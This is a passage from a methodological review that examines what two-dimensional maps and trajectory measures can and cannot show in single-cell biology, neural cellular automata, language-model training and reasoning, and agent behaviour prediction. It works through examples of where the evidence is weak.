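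When two cells are linked with a weight of 1, smoothing divides the difference between their estimated velocities by 1 + 2ρ, whether that difference is noise or the start of a fork. With ρ = 1, this helps if both cells belong to the same branch and have a true sideways velocity of 1, because noisy estimates of 1.3 and 0.7 become 1.1 and 0.9. But if the cells belong to different branches and have true sideways velocities of 1 and −1, smoothing turns perfect estimates into 0.33 and −0.33. At ρ = 4.5, the branching velocities would be only 0.1 and −0.1, and both arrows would point almost straight ahead.

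For a whole graph, Meng and Wang split the velocities into patterns, each with a number λₖ that is large if the pattern changes sharply between linked cells. Smoothing divides pattern k by 1 + ρλₖ. If the original estimates have no systematic error and independent noise of variance σ² in each of q coordinates, the expected total squared error is

Σₖ (ρλₖ / (1 + ρλₖ))² ‖Ṽₖ‖² + qσ² Σₖ 1 / (1 + ρλₖ)²,

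where Ṽₖ is the true amount of pattern k. The first sum is the real variation that smoothing removes, and the second is the noise that remains. Stronger smoothing raises the first and lowers the second.

Collecting more cells may not solve the problem. It brings each cell's neighbours closer, but near a fork they can still come from both branches. Meng and Wang show that if the links between branches stay strong enough relative to the smoothing, the error in the difference between the branches does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. This is a mathematical result, and its effect on real arrows depends on how many links cross each fork and how strongly the software smooths. Still, the weakness is at forks, and the direction after a fork is usually what a reader wants to know.

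### Forecasting without the map

Biologists can also use velocities without drawing arrows. The program CellRank uses them to calculate where each cell is likely to end up (Lange, Bergen and colleagues, 2022, *CellRank for directed single-cell fate mapping*). It gives each cell a probability of changing into each of its neighbours in the original space, based on whether the neighbour lies in the direction of the cell's velocity and on how similar the two cells are. CellRank then finds groups that cells following these probabilities would rarely leave, and calculates each cell's chance of reaching each group.

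For example, suppose cell A changes into B with probability 0.6 and reaches a dead end with probability 0.4, while B changes back into A with probability 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Their chances of eventual success, p_A and p_B, satisfy p_A = 0.6 p_B and p_B = 0.5 p_A + 0.5, so p_A is about 0.43 and p_B about 0.71. An arrow from A to B would show the most likely next step, but A is more likely to fail than to succeed.

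Lange and colleagues tested CellRank on 48,515 mouse cells during an attempt to turn connective-tissue cells into precursors of gut and liver tissue. Only about 1 per cent of such cells succeed. The researchers used inherited genetic barcodes to identify which early cells had successful relatives later. This gave them a likely outcome for 3,049 cells that did not depend on the velocities. Arrows on a t-SNE map showed no route to the successful state and falsely showed a route from it to the dead-end state. CellRank's probabilities were highly predictive of the outcome, though less so for cells from earlier days.

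This is better evidence of prediction than an attractive flow of arrows, because the researchers could compare CellRank's probabilities with separately recorded outcomes. But the evidence comes from the program's own developers. The data also included cells from the final days, so CellRank was matching early cells to end states already in the data. The test does not show that it could forecast an end state before any cell had reached it. CellRank also relies on a neighbour graph, and errors in that graph can carry over into its results.

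In a second study, CellRank suggested an unexpected change in injured mouse lungs, from mucus-producing goblet cells to basal stem cells. Lange and colleagues looked for the intermediate cells that this change would require, and found them in mice 10 days after injury but not in uninjured mice or about three weeks after injury. This is valuable evidence for the intermediate state because it came from a new experiment that could have failed to find those cells. It did not establish the direction of the change, since cells changing from basal to goblet could pass through the same state.

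Lange and colleagues advise against using arrows on two- or three-dimensional maps to answer detailed questions about trajectories. They object that the maps are distorted, and that the arrows hide uncertainty in the velocities and show only the next short movement.

### Walks through a graph of sentences

A program may also have chosen the steps of a path on a map, without any system having moved. Zhao (2026) studies such paths in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*. Zhao collected short first-person and reflective sentences and sorted them into seven tiers: Collapse, Striving, Conflict, Activation, Growth, Clarity and Unity. Each sentence also has a score from −5 to 5, such as −4.80 for "I feel worthless no matter what I do" and 4.55 for "There is no meditator, only meditation". The tiers draw on religious, philosophical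 and psychological accounts of human consciousness. Zhao treats them as a working hypothesis and does not claim that the models have experiences.

Sentence-encoding language models, including BGE and Qwen, turned each sentence into a vector. Zhao linked each vector to its k nearest neighbours and fitted a linear formula, f(x) = wᵀx + b, to predict the scores. On held-out sentences, the formula accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in scores for BGE and 76 per cent for Qwen.

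Each walk starts at a sentence in one of the three lowest tiers. From sentence i, it may move only to a neighbour j with a higher predicted score, apart from a small tolerance. Writing Δ for the increase wᵀ(xⱼ − xᵢ), the program gives each permitted move a utility

U = λ_sim cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) + λ_Δ Δ − λ_jump Δ²,

and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to exp(U/τ), where τ controls how random the choice is. The walk ends when no permitted move remains or it reaches a maximum length.

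| Model | k | Walks ending in Unity | Passing through Activation | Passing through Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 15 | 78% | 89% | 76% |
| BGE | 30 | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| Qwen | 15 | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen | 30 | 97% | 98% | 86% |

The rule itself produces most of this result. A walk that must keep raising its predicted score will end at a high predicted score unless it gets stuck, and sentences with high predicted scores mostly belong to the top tiers. The same rule could lead from short sentences to long ones if the formula were fitted to sentence length instead. Reversing the sign of w should send walks from Unity down to Collapse. Zhao does not report a reversed walk, or a walk guided by shuffled scores, so the percentages have no baseline. They do show that the graph seldom traps a climbing walk in the lower tiers. For BGE at k = 15, the remaining 22 per cent ended in Clarity,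 just below the top.

The rule also favours the middle tiers. The term −λ_jump Δ² penalises large increases, and Zhao explains that it discourages walks from skipping intermediate states. With λ_Δ = 1 and λ_jump = 0.5, for example, the last two terms of the utility add up to 0.5 for an increase of 1 and 0 for an increase of 2. A walk that climbs in moderate steps will usually pass through the middle of the scale.

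Zhao did use shuffled scores as a control in a different analysis. Removing the direction w from BGE's vectors reduced the explained variation in scores by 15 percentage points, while removing a direction learned from shuffled scores had no effect. This is good evidence that the vectors contain information about the scores, but the analysis does not test where the walks go.

A control in an appendix removes the scores from the walk. At each step, the program moves to the most similar unvisited neighbour, and it stops when it reaches Unity or the maximum length. Every walk reached Unity, after an average of 48.5 steps for BGE and 55.4 for Qwen. Zhao interprets this as evidence that a route from low to high tiers is intrinsic to the space.

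The stopping rule makes that interpretation doubtful. The walk cannot settle in a lower tier because it is not allowed to revisit sentences, and it cannot leave Unity because it stops there. If the program drew sentences at random from seven tiers of equal size, it would reach Unity after seven draws on average, and 99.9 per cent of attempts would succeed within 48 draws. A walk that began in Unity and stopped only on reaching Collapse would probably reach Collapse just as reliably. The success rate therefore shows only that the graph is connected, and is not evidence that it leads upwards.

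The order of the tiers along these walks is more informative. With random draws from equal tiers, Activation would appear before Unity half the time. In the control, it did so in 98.5 per cent of walks for BGE and 92.8 per cent for Qwen, which suggests that sentences about regaining control lie between the lower tiers and Unity. This order reflects which sentences resemble each other and is not evidence of a direction of change.

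The models encoded each sentence separately, and Zhao's program then chose an order for them, so no language model passed through these states in sequence. Zhao states in the appendix that the walks are a diagnostic of the geometry, not a realistic picture of how a language model behaves while it runs. Drawn as a line on a UMAP map, however, the path looks like a recorded trajectory from despair to serenity.

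### Attractors

Some researchers infer from the end of a path that the system has reached an attractor. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a range of starting points and then stays near. The starting points that lead to it form its basin. A single path that comes to rest is weak evidence of an attractor, because it doesn't show whether the system would reach the same states from other starting points.

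Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, use a UMAP map to make claims about where a system goes. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all use the same small neural network to update their values, with information only from close neighbours. They trained automata with about 9,800 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. In one experiment, they started a "student" automaton with the final hidden values of a trained "teacher", and mapped the automata's hidden states as they processed a single digit. They describe the student without the teacher's values as crossing a "chaotic transient" region before settling into a "global attractor basin", and the student with them as moving smoothly to its own attractor.

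The map cannot support these descriptions. UMAP gives each point its own distance scale, so a stretch of the path with large steps may look like one with tiny steps, and the reader cannot tell whether the system is slowing down. A tangled stretch is not evidence of chaos in the technical sense, where tiny differences between starting states grow quickly. A path for one digit cannot reveal a basin, and even a random walk can appear to settle at the end of its path.

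Guichard and Nichele also measured the variance of the hidden values across the grid, which does not depend on the map. It rose quickly and then levelled off. This is better evidence that something stabilises, but the variance can stay constant while the state keeps changing. For example, if a row of four cells goes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0), its variance is 0.1875 at every step. The distance between successive hidden states, calculated from all the values, would show whether the automaton had stopped changing.

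Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, defines attractors without a map. An agentic loop here is a language model that repeatedly applies the same instruction to its own last output. A separate model turns each output into a vector, and Tacheny compares the vectors by cosine similarity, adjusted to match human judgements of meaning. A stretch of the trajectory counts as a cluster if it meets two requirements:

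- Each output has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before.
- No output differs from the centre of the cluster by more than a chosen limit, ρ, where the difference is 1 minus the similarity.

The cluster continues through up to two violations in a row. The attractor is the cluster's centre, the average of its vectors scaled to length 1.

Tacheny ran two 50-step loops with an 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. In one loop, the instruction was to make the sentence more fluent while preserving its meaning. Similarity between successive outputs ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original sentence settled near 0.75. In the other loop, the instruction was to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea. Similarity between successive outputs mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6, and no cluster formed at any of the three limits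 tested.

This definition has a clear advantage over reading a UMAP path. It states in advance what would count as settling, applies the same test to both loops, and gives a negative answer for one of them. But the number of attractors in the paraphrasing loop depends on ρ:

| Limit ρ | Clusters in the paraphrasing loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.2, the first cluster covers steps 0 to 18 and the second covers steps 21 to 50. Someone who stopped the loop at step 18 would have found one attractor and might have predicted that the loop would stay there, but at this limit the prediction would have failed three steps later. Clusters persist at all three limits, which Tacheny regards as a sign of robustness, and the contrast with the negation loop is clear at each limit. However, whether the loop appears to move from one region to another depends on the limit used.

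The experiment also does not show that the region attracts anything. An instruction to preserve meaning should keep a sentence about music close to other sentences about music. Each starting sentence might then produce its own "attractor", which would only show that the model followed the instruction. To test for attraction in the usual sense, a researcher could start the loop from several different sentences, or replace an output halfway through with an unrelated one, and measure in the original space whether the trajectories come together. Tacheny reports one run of each loop, but the model samples its words at random, so each condition would need several runs.

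## What have maps shown about how language models learn and reason?

Even a distorted map can be useful if it leads researchers to a pattern that other measurements then confirm. For example, in *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped a small language model at four points in its training, and one feature of the maps led them to a structure that earlier studies of the same model had missed.

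### A small language model in training

The model has about 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Wang and colleagues describe each token in its context by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head.

To see what a susceptibility measures, imagine making many small random changes to the parameters of one head. After each change, record how much the model's average loss on all text rises, and how much more the loss on one particular token rises than that average. (The loss on a token is high when the model gives it a low probability.) The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities:

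χ = −Cov(rise in average loss, rise in this token's loss − rise in average loss).

Suppose three changes to the head raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the token's loss rises by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 more than the average. The covariance is positive, so the susceptibility is negative. Damage to the head makes the token less likely, so the head was helping to predict it. A positive susceptibility means that damage makes the token more likely, so the head was suppressing it.

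These vectors describe how a prediction depends on the heads, not how the network encodes the input, so they are not representations in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues calculated them for 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 text collections, after 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 training steps. They used UMAP to reduce the vectors to three dimensions, and the published pictures show the result from different angles. The colours mark eight patterns, such as numbers, spacing and the beginnings of words.

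The final map looks like a long, thin snake with coloured stripes, but it is not a trajectory. It has this shape because the first principal component holds most of the variance. At the end of training, the first component holds 95.19 per cent and the second holds 2.62 per cent, so the original cloud of points is about six times as long as it is wide (√(95.19/2.62) ≈ 6). At step 900, the first component holds 98.81 per cent, so the cloud is at least nine times as long as it is wide, and the snake on the map is thinner too. The first component has the same sign for all 16 heads, so a token's place along the snake mostly reflects its average susceptibility, from tokens that most heads suppress at one end to tokens that most heads help to predict at the other.

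Each checkpoint has its own map, so a reader cannot measure how far a group of tokens moved between checkpoints. Wang and colleagues therefore also averaged the original susceptibilities for each pattern throughout training, using about 2 million tokens.

They first looked for the model's induction circuit, which earlier studies had already found. This group of attention heads helps the model repeat sequences. If "Ada Byron" appears once in a text, the circuit makes "Byron" more likely after the next "Ada". At step 9,000, tokens that complete such repeats were scattered through the body of the snake. By step 17,500, they formed a band along one side, and the body had thickened.

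Because the circuit was already known, it could be used to check the map, and evidence from outside the picture supports this change. Among the induction tokens, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between the two checkpoints. The heads that stand out in that component are the ones earlier studies had identified. Two scores that use neither susceptibilities nor maps also place most of the circuit's development in the same period, although a third measure rises more gradually from about step 2,000.

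The new finding is about spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks. At step 9,000, some of them had separated from the snake's body. By step 17,500, this group had joined the body at one end, and by the end of training it formed a fin along its back. Every token in the fin follows other spacing tokens. Tokens nearer the fin's edge tend to follow more of them, and some at the edge follow hundreds of spaces.

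To guard against false clusters, Wang and colleagues varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 15 to 1,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. For the largest value they used only an eighth of the points, which is equivalent to about 8,000 neighbours in the full data. They also changed the minimum distance from 0 to 0.5, which made little difference. For the early separation of the spacing tokens, they report a narrower check, in which the group stayed separate when the number of neighbours rose from 45 to 125.

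A PCA plot of the first three components would not have shown the fin, because in those components its tokens sit in a dense cluster inside the snake's head. The differences that set them apart must therefore lie mainly in later components, each of which accounts for at most 0.33 per cent of the variance. UMAP can display such small differences because it gives each point its own distance scale, but for the same reason the size of the fin is a poor guide to how different its tokens are.

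The best evidence for the fin comes from the original susceptibilities, whose averages change steadily as the number of preceding spacing tokens increases. Wang and colleagues trained three more models with different starting parameters and a different order of training data, and all four models had a fin at the end of training. The early separation appeared in only two of the four, so the fin is much better established than the account of how it formed.

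Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way of counting spaces, possibly spread across many heads, but they can't fully explain how it would work. The averages show that the heads' influence varies with the number of spaces, but this doesn't establish that the model counts them. Long runs of spaces are probably more common in computer code than in prose, for example, so the fin could partly reflect the kind of text. Comparing runs of different lengths within the same kind of text would help distinguish these explanations.

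The model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also leaves many spaces as separate tokens, which may make this structure unusually prominent. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method can find new structure in larger models. In this model, the map led to a hypothesis that the more familiar PCA plot would not have.

### Distances to the possible answers

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, map the written reasoning of language models on multiple-choice questions. Their program splits the reasoning into sentences. After each one, it calculates how probable the model would find each answer option as the next piece of text, and converts this into a distance:

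d(s, c) = p(c | s)^(−1/|c|).

Here s is the question and the reasoning so far, c is an option and |c| is its number of tokens. A one-token option with probability 0.5 is at distance 2, and one with probability 0.01 is at distance 100. The program divides the distances by their sum, so a question with five options gives five numbers that add up to 1. It always puts the correct answer first, so different questions can share a map.

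Each option also has a landmark, a vector with 0 for that option and 1/k for each of the others, where k is the number of options. t-SNE places the states and landmarks on the same map. Zhou and colleagues then plot the density of the dots separately for right and wrong chains and for each fifth of the reasoning.

The table gives four possible states for a question with five one-token options, to show what these positions can and cannot mean. The last column gives the vector's entropy, which Zhou and colleagues use as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

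| Probabilities of the five options | Vector | Distance from first landmark | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 for each | 0.20 for each | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 0.96, then 0.01 for each | 0.003, then 0.249 for each | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.0625 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.17, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.24 | 1.39 |
| 0.2475 for the first four, 0.01 for the last | 0.035 for the first four, 0.861 for the last | 0.72 | 0.60 |

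A state's nearest landmark in the original space always belongs to the option with the smallest distance, so it correctly identifies the model's current favourite. But the state's closeness to that landmark does not measure confidence. In the third row the first option is a clear favourite, yet the state is farther from that option's landmark than a state with no preference at all. The entropy is even more misleading. It is supposed to be low when the model strongly prefers one option, but it is lowest in the fourth row, where the model has ruled out one option and is undecided among the other four, because the formula uses distances in place of probabilities. The uncertainty trends that Zhou and colleagues report are therefore hard to interpret.

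One of the four data sets, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions, so each state has two numbers that add up to 1, and the first determines the second. t-SNE spreads this single quantity over two dimensions. A plain graph of it against the stage of reasoning would show everything the map could.

Zhou and colleagues mapped ten chains of reasoning for each of 50 questions from each data set. Wrong chains usually gathered near a wrong answer early, sometimes after 20 to 40 per cent of the reasoning, while right chains gathered near the right answer only in the last fifth. Maps made with UMAP and a related method, PaCMAP, gave the same impression, so t-SNE is unlikely to have caused the pattern.

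To test the difference in timing, they fitted the formula

log dᵢ ≈ α + βi

to each chain, where i is the step and dᵢ is the distance still to go. The factor e^β is the average change in distance per step. For ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it was 1.026 for right chains and 0.975 for wrong ones. Over ten steps, the distance would grow by 29 per cent in a right chain and shrink by 22 per cent in a wrong one. Three other ways of prompting or searching gave differences in the same direction.

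These figures are evidence that right and wrong chains differ, but they do not quite confirm what the maps seem to show. A factor above 1 means that right chains moved away from their destination on average, which is not the same as arriving late. The paper also defines dᵢ inconsistently, as the distance to the chain's last state in one place, to its final answer in another and to the correct answer in a third. This matters for wrong chains, which can approach their own final answer without approaching the correct one.

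Another measure, consistency, is the share of steps at which the model's top option is the same as at the end. Chains of reasoning that reached the right answer were more consistent than those that reached a wrong one. As a control, Zhou and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters generate random thoughts, which they joined into chains of 2 to 32. The average consistency of these chains was between 0.66 and 0.92, compared with 0.48 for the same model's real reasoning. Among the random chains, wrong ones were more consistent than right ones at every length. High consistency may therefore mean only that the reasoning has little effect on the answer, though the control used only ten questions, so the comparison is rough.

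The vectors also make it easy to find individual chains that deserve a closer look. In one question, a shop raises a price by 60 per cent and then takes 20 per cent off. The correct answer is option B, a 28 per cent increase. One chain calculated 28 per cent, and its distance from the correct option was then only 0.077. It then chose option C, and the distance rose to 0.182. Only 9 of 500 chains approached the correct answer and then moved away from it like this. A person must still read the text of these chains to see what went wrong.

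### How well the answer distances predict success

Zhou and colleagues used the same vectors to predict whether a finished chain had reached the right answer. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many simple decision trees, on 20 questions from each data set and tested it on other questions. Its inputs are the distances and the consistency at each step. Some of the paper's tables call the distances "2D information", but they are not positions on the map.

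The predictor scores ten chains for the same question, and these scores become weights in a vote on the answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the weighted vote was 0 to 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the gain was at most 1 point. With 50 test questions, each question accounts for 2 points, so many of these gains are too small to mean much. Zhou and colleagues also trained a predictor on each of the four data sets and tested it on all four. Accuracy did not change in 9 of the 16 combinations and rose by 0.7 to 6 points in the other 7.

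The gain was much larger on StrategyQA when the number of chains increased. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy with the predictor rose from 32 per cent with one chain to 66 per cent with 50, while ordinary voting stayed near 30 per cent. But these are yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent, and choosing the opposite of the majority would score about 70 per cent if every chain gave a usable answer. The predictor may have learned mainly that the usual answer was wrong, or that some chains had no usable answer.

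Testing the predictor on held-out questions is fairer than relying on an attractive map. A stronger test would compare the predictor with a vote that weights each chain's answer by the probability the model gives it at the final step. If the vote did as well, the path leading to the answer would add nothing to the prediction. The predictor also needs the complete chain, so it cannot forecast where unfinished reasoning will go.

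The maps led to a hypothesis about timing, which the original vectors partly support. The predictor's modest success does not depend on the maps.

### Why longer reasoning looks less direct

Zhou and colleagues also report that methods with more direct paths are more accurate. They measure directness as "speed", the straight-line distance between the first and last states divided by the length of the path between them. Step-by-step reasoning had a speed of 0.322 and an accuracy of 84.4 per cent, compared with 0.198 and 75.8 per cent for a search method that explores many branches. Two other methods fell in between on both measures.

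The evidence for this claim is weak. Zhou and colleagues calculated speed from positions on the t-SNE map, although they state in their appendix that all the core claims hold in the original space. The averages for four methods would also fall into the same order by chance one time in 24.

Speed also depends on the number of steps. A random walk of n equal steps in many dimensions ends about √n step lengths from its start, so its speed is about 1/√n. Random walks of about 10 and 26 steps would have the same speeds as the two methods above, without any difference in the quality of reasoning.

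In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) studied this problem in the original space. They compared six matched pairs of models, each pairing a reasoning model, which has extra training to write long chains of reasoning, with an ordinary model that follows instructions. They used 500 problems each in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once). As each model wrote its solution, they recorded its hidden state every ten tokens at five layers. They calculated directness as Zhou and colleagues calculated speed, but from the full hidden states.

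They also needed a scale of difficulty. For this they used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)),

where θ is the ability of the model and b is the difficulty of the problem. When the two are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and when b is higher by 1, it is 27 per cent. Results from 32 models determined the difficulties. These agreed moderately with outside measures such as programming contest ratings, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56.

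The models wrote longer solutions to harder problems, and longer paths are less direct. In competitive programming, the median rank correlation between problem difficulty and the directness of the reasoning models' paths was −0.73. Someone looking at these paths might conclude that models reason less directly when problems are hard.

To remove the effect of length, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens, separately for each model and layer. They then correlated difficulty with what was left over. Difficulty itself is not something they corrected for. It is the variable whose connection with the shape of the path they wanted to measure. After the correction, the median correlations were:

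| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

In programming, the sign reversed for all six reasoning models, so that among solutions of the same length, harder problems went with more direct paths. This was not true of the ordinary models. In Boolean satisfiability, the association was about equally strong in both kinds of model, so it does not distinguish them. In mathematics, the association was close to zero for the reasoning models and slightly negative for the others. Gjølbye and colleagues say the reversal occurred in all three subjects, but the mathematics results barely support this.

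The programming result passed several further checks. It appeared at all five layers, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.48 for the reasoning models. It remained when correct and incorrect solutions were analysed separately, though smaller for the incorrect ones. Two of the reasoning models came from the same ordinary model through different kinds of training, and both differed from it in the same way. The connection also appeared in the first tenth of the solution.

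The result is more sensitive to the method of correction. If directness depended only on length and equalled 1/√N for a solution of N tokens, solutions of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens would have values of 0.100, 0.032 and 0.010. A straight line fitted to these values against log N would leave residuals of about +0.008, −0.016 and +0.008, so the longest solution would wrongly look more direct than expected. Correcting with 1/√N avoids this error, and Gjølbye and colleagues found that it gave almost the same results as their main method, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

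Two other corrections did not agree with the main results. Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave a rank correlation of −0.003 with those results, and comparing solutions of similar length gave −0.62. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models in programming remained under all four methods but varied in size. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

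They also measured how much the sharpness of the bends varies along a path. After the main correction, this variation decreased with difficulty in the reasoning models (a median correlation of −0.52) and hardly changed in the ordinary ones. They describe this measure as more stable, but the median correlation for the reasoning models ranged from about −0.5 to −0.02 across the four corrections. The measure also still depended somewhat on length after the main correction.

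The end of the reasoning is harder to locate in ordinary models than in reasoning models, which usually mark it. For ordinary models, the researchers had to look for signs of an answer, such as the start of a block of code. Changing the rule for where the reasoning ends altered the correlations by an average of 0.009 for reasoning models and 0.090 for ordinary ones. The 0.090 change is small compared with the gap of 0.45 in programming, but not compared with the gap of 0.16 in mathematics.

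The cause of the difference is unknown. In programming, the reasoning models' hidden states at the end of the prompt did not reveal a problem's difficulty more clearly than the ordinary models' did. Difficulty and directness were more strongly connected when the written reasoning contained more changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty, but the text and the hidden states come from the same process, so this does not show which affects the other. Pushing the hidden states in the direction that encodes difficulty did not change the paths in a regular way.

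None of these results depends on a two-dimensional map, but they give a reason to distrust maps that compare short and long chains of reasoning, because the long chains would look more tangled even if the models worked the same way.

### Reasoning in hidden states

In the models that Duraipandian and colleagues studied, every trajectory has six hidden states, so length is not a problem. One model, COCONUT, feeds each hidden state back into the network as the next input. Another, CODI, learns by imitating written reasoning. The researchers also tested versions of both that were also trained with SIM-CoT, which ties each hidden state to a written step.

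Duraipandian and colleagues list five ways of drawing the states, including t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE. They also use dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which, unlike those three, takes account of the order of the states. It fits a single linear rule that turns each state into the next, then draws the states along the main patterns of change in that rule. On the DMD maps, CODI's states form two compact groups, while COCONUT's start near the centre and spread outwards like the wings of a butterfly. SIM-CoT makes CODI's groups tighter and reduces COCONUT's spread. The researchers describe CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system.

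Their measurements, all made in the original space, do not fully justify these names. One of them compares the lengths of successive steps:

λ(t) = log(‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ / ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖).

Duraipandian and colleagues call λ a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity. A true Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two trajectories that start close together separate, whereas λ uses only one trajectory. If two systems start 0.01 apart and both move 1, 2 and 4 units in the same direction, λ is positive at each comparison, yet they remain 0.01 apart. Duraipandian and colleagues also reran the models with small amounts of noise in the input, which tests sensitivity more directly.

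For COCONUT, a short step between the second and third states has been interpreted as possible premature convergence, and a jump in λ at the third state as exploration of several lines of reasoning. Both may reflect the same short step. If a path has steps of 10, 5 and 10 units, λ is −0.69 when the step shortens and +0.69 when it returns to its usual length. The jump disappears with SIM-CoT, so the extra training seems to make the steps more even, but λ alone cannot show that the model had been exploring alternatives.

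The direction of the steps raises another doubt about CODI. In its standard version, the cosine between consecutive steps is mostly negative, so most steps partly reverse the one before. The states could therefore stay within bounds by moving back and forth between two places, without settling down. Reversals can also occur when the order of the states means nothing. If the states were independent random points around the same centre in a space of many dimensions, the cosine would be about −0.5, because consecutive steps share the middle state. Comparing the real paths with the same states in shuffled order would show how much of the reversal depends on the order of reasoning.

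The DMD maps illustrate a difference between the two models that also appears in part in the step measurements. The maps could suggest a more specific hypothesis, that CODI alternates between two kinds of state. Duraipandian and colleagues cite earlier work that found CODI's states alternate between storing information and calculating with it. Checking whether odd and even steps form separate groups in the original space would connect the maps to that finding.

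Maps can also motivate a measurement that later replaces them. In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used UMAP to compare hidden states from faithful and unfaithful reasoning, which formed visibly different regions. They then developed a score for training models to reason better. One part of the score measures how unusual the final hidden state is, using a neural network that compresses hidden states into shorter vectors. The other part tracks how the model's uncertainty about its answer changes during the reasoning. Neither part uses positions on the map.

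Something simpler than faithfulness may explain the separation on that map. The unfaithful examples came from a benchmark whose creators deliberately inserted errors into the reasoning, so they may differ from the faithful ones in style or origin as well as in quality. A fairer comparison would use right and wrong reasoning that the same model wrote under the same conditions. Success in training with the combined score would not show that the separation reflects faithfulness either, because the improvement could come from the part of the score that tracks uncertainty.

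## Can representations predict what a model or an agent will do?

Vectors taken from a model or an agent can predict some of what it will do, such as whether an attempt at a task will succeed. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the original vectors or from reductions to dozens of dimensions, not from positions on a two-dimensional map. Such a map may lose the information that made the predictions possible.

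### Comparing agents without running them

Fujikawa and colleagues try to predict how agents will behave before anyone runs them. They start with a fixed set of recorded runs, mostly by other agents. At each step of a record, they calculate the probability that the new agent would take the recorded next action. They then take the logarithms of these probabilities and subtract the average logarithm to get the agent's coordinates. For example, two agents with log-probabilities of (−1, −2, −3) and (−2, −3, −4) for three recorded actions both have the coordinates (1, 0, −1), because they differ only in overall confidence.

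The researchers want these coordinates to reveal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the runs that two agents would produce. For agents i and j, this is

K_ij = E_i Σ_t KL(π_i(·|h_t), π_j(·|h_t)),

where π_i(·|h_t) contains agent i's probabilities for its next action after the history h_t, and E_i is an average over agent i's own runs. Measuring the divergence directly means running the agents. The estimate requires only their coordinates:

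K_ij ≈ (T̄/2) D²,

where T̄ is the average number of steps in a recorded run and D² is the average squared difference between the agents' coordinates.

With an unlimited supply of records, the error of this estimate is at most

ε³ E_i[T] / 6 + λ T_max ε² / 2 + μ² / (2T̄).

Here T is the number of steps in a run and T_max is the maximum number allowed. The proof assumes that the two agents' log-probabilities for an action never differ by more than ε. It also assumes that the distribution of each agent's own runs differs from that of the recorded runs by at most λ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The last term depends on μ, the average difference between the agents' log-probabilities for a whole recorded run.

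This guarantee is useful only for very similar agents. Suppose every run has 20 steps, λ = 0.1 and μ = 0. If ε = 0.1, the true divergence is at most 0.1 and the error is at most 0.013. If ε = 3, one agent can be about 20 times as likely as the other to take some action. The guarantee is then uninformative, because the error bound is 99 and the true divergence is at most 90.

Fujikawa and colleagues therefore tested the estimate on eight models that may differ by much more than the proof allows. All eight attempted the same 988 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and every model scored every run. Across the 28 pairs of models, the estimated and measured divergences had a rank correlation of 0.95, but the estimates were typically 7.5 times too high. This factor stayed between 7.5 and 7.6 as the number of runs increased from 100 to 3,200.

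The coordinates can therefore rank pairs of models by similarity, but they do not measure how different two models are. The conditions also favoured the ranking, because the records came in equal shares from the eight models tested. When the records came from only two of those models, the rank correlation was 0.88.

Predicting the success rates of 100 models, each held out in turn, is a harder test. All the coordinates came from ALFWorld records, so the other three environments also test whether the method carries over to new kinds of task. The table gives correlations with the true success rates:

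| Environment | Average of nearest neighbours | Ridge regression on coordinates | Parameter count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld (text-based games) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

In ALFWorld, the nearest-neighbour method had a typical error of 9.0 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for parameter count. On MiniWoB++, its typical error was 28.2 points, slightly worse than the 27.5 points from guessing the other models' average success rate, which uses no information about the model being predicted.

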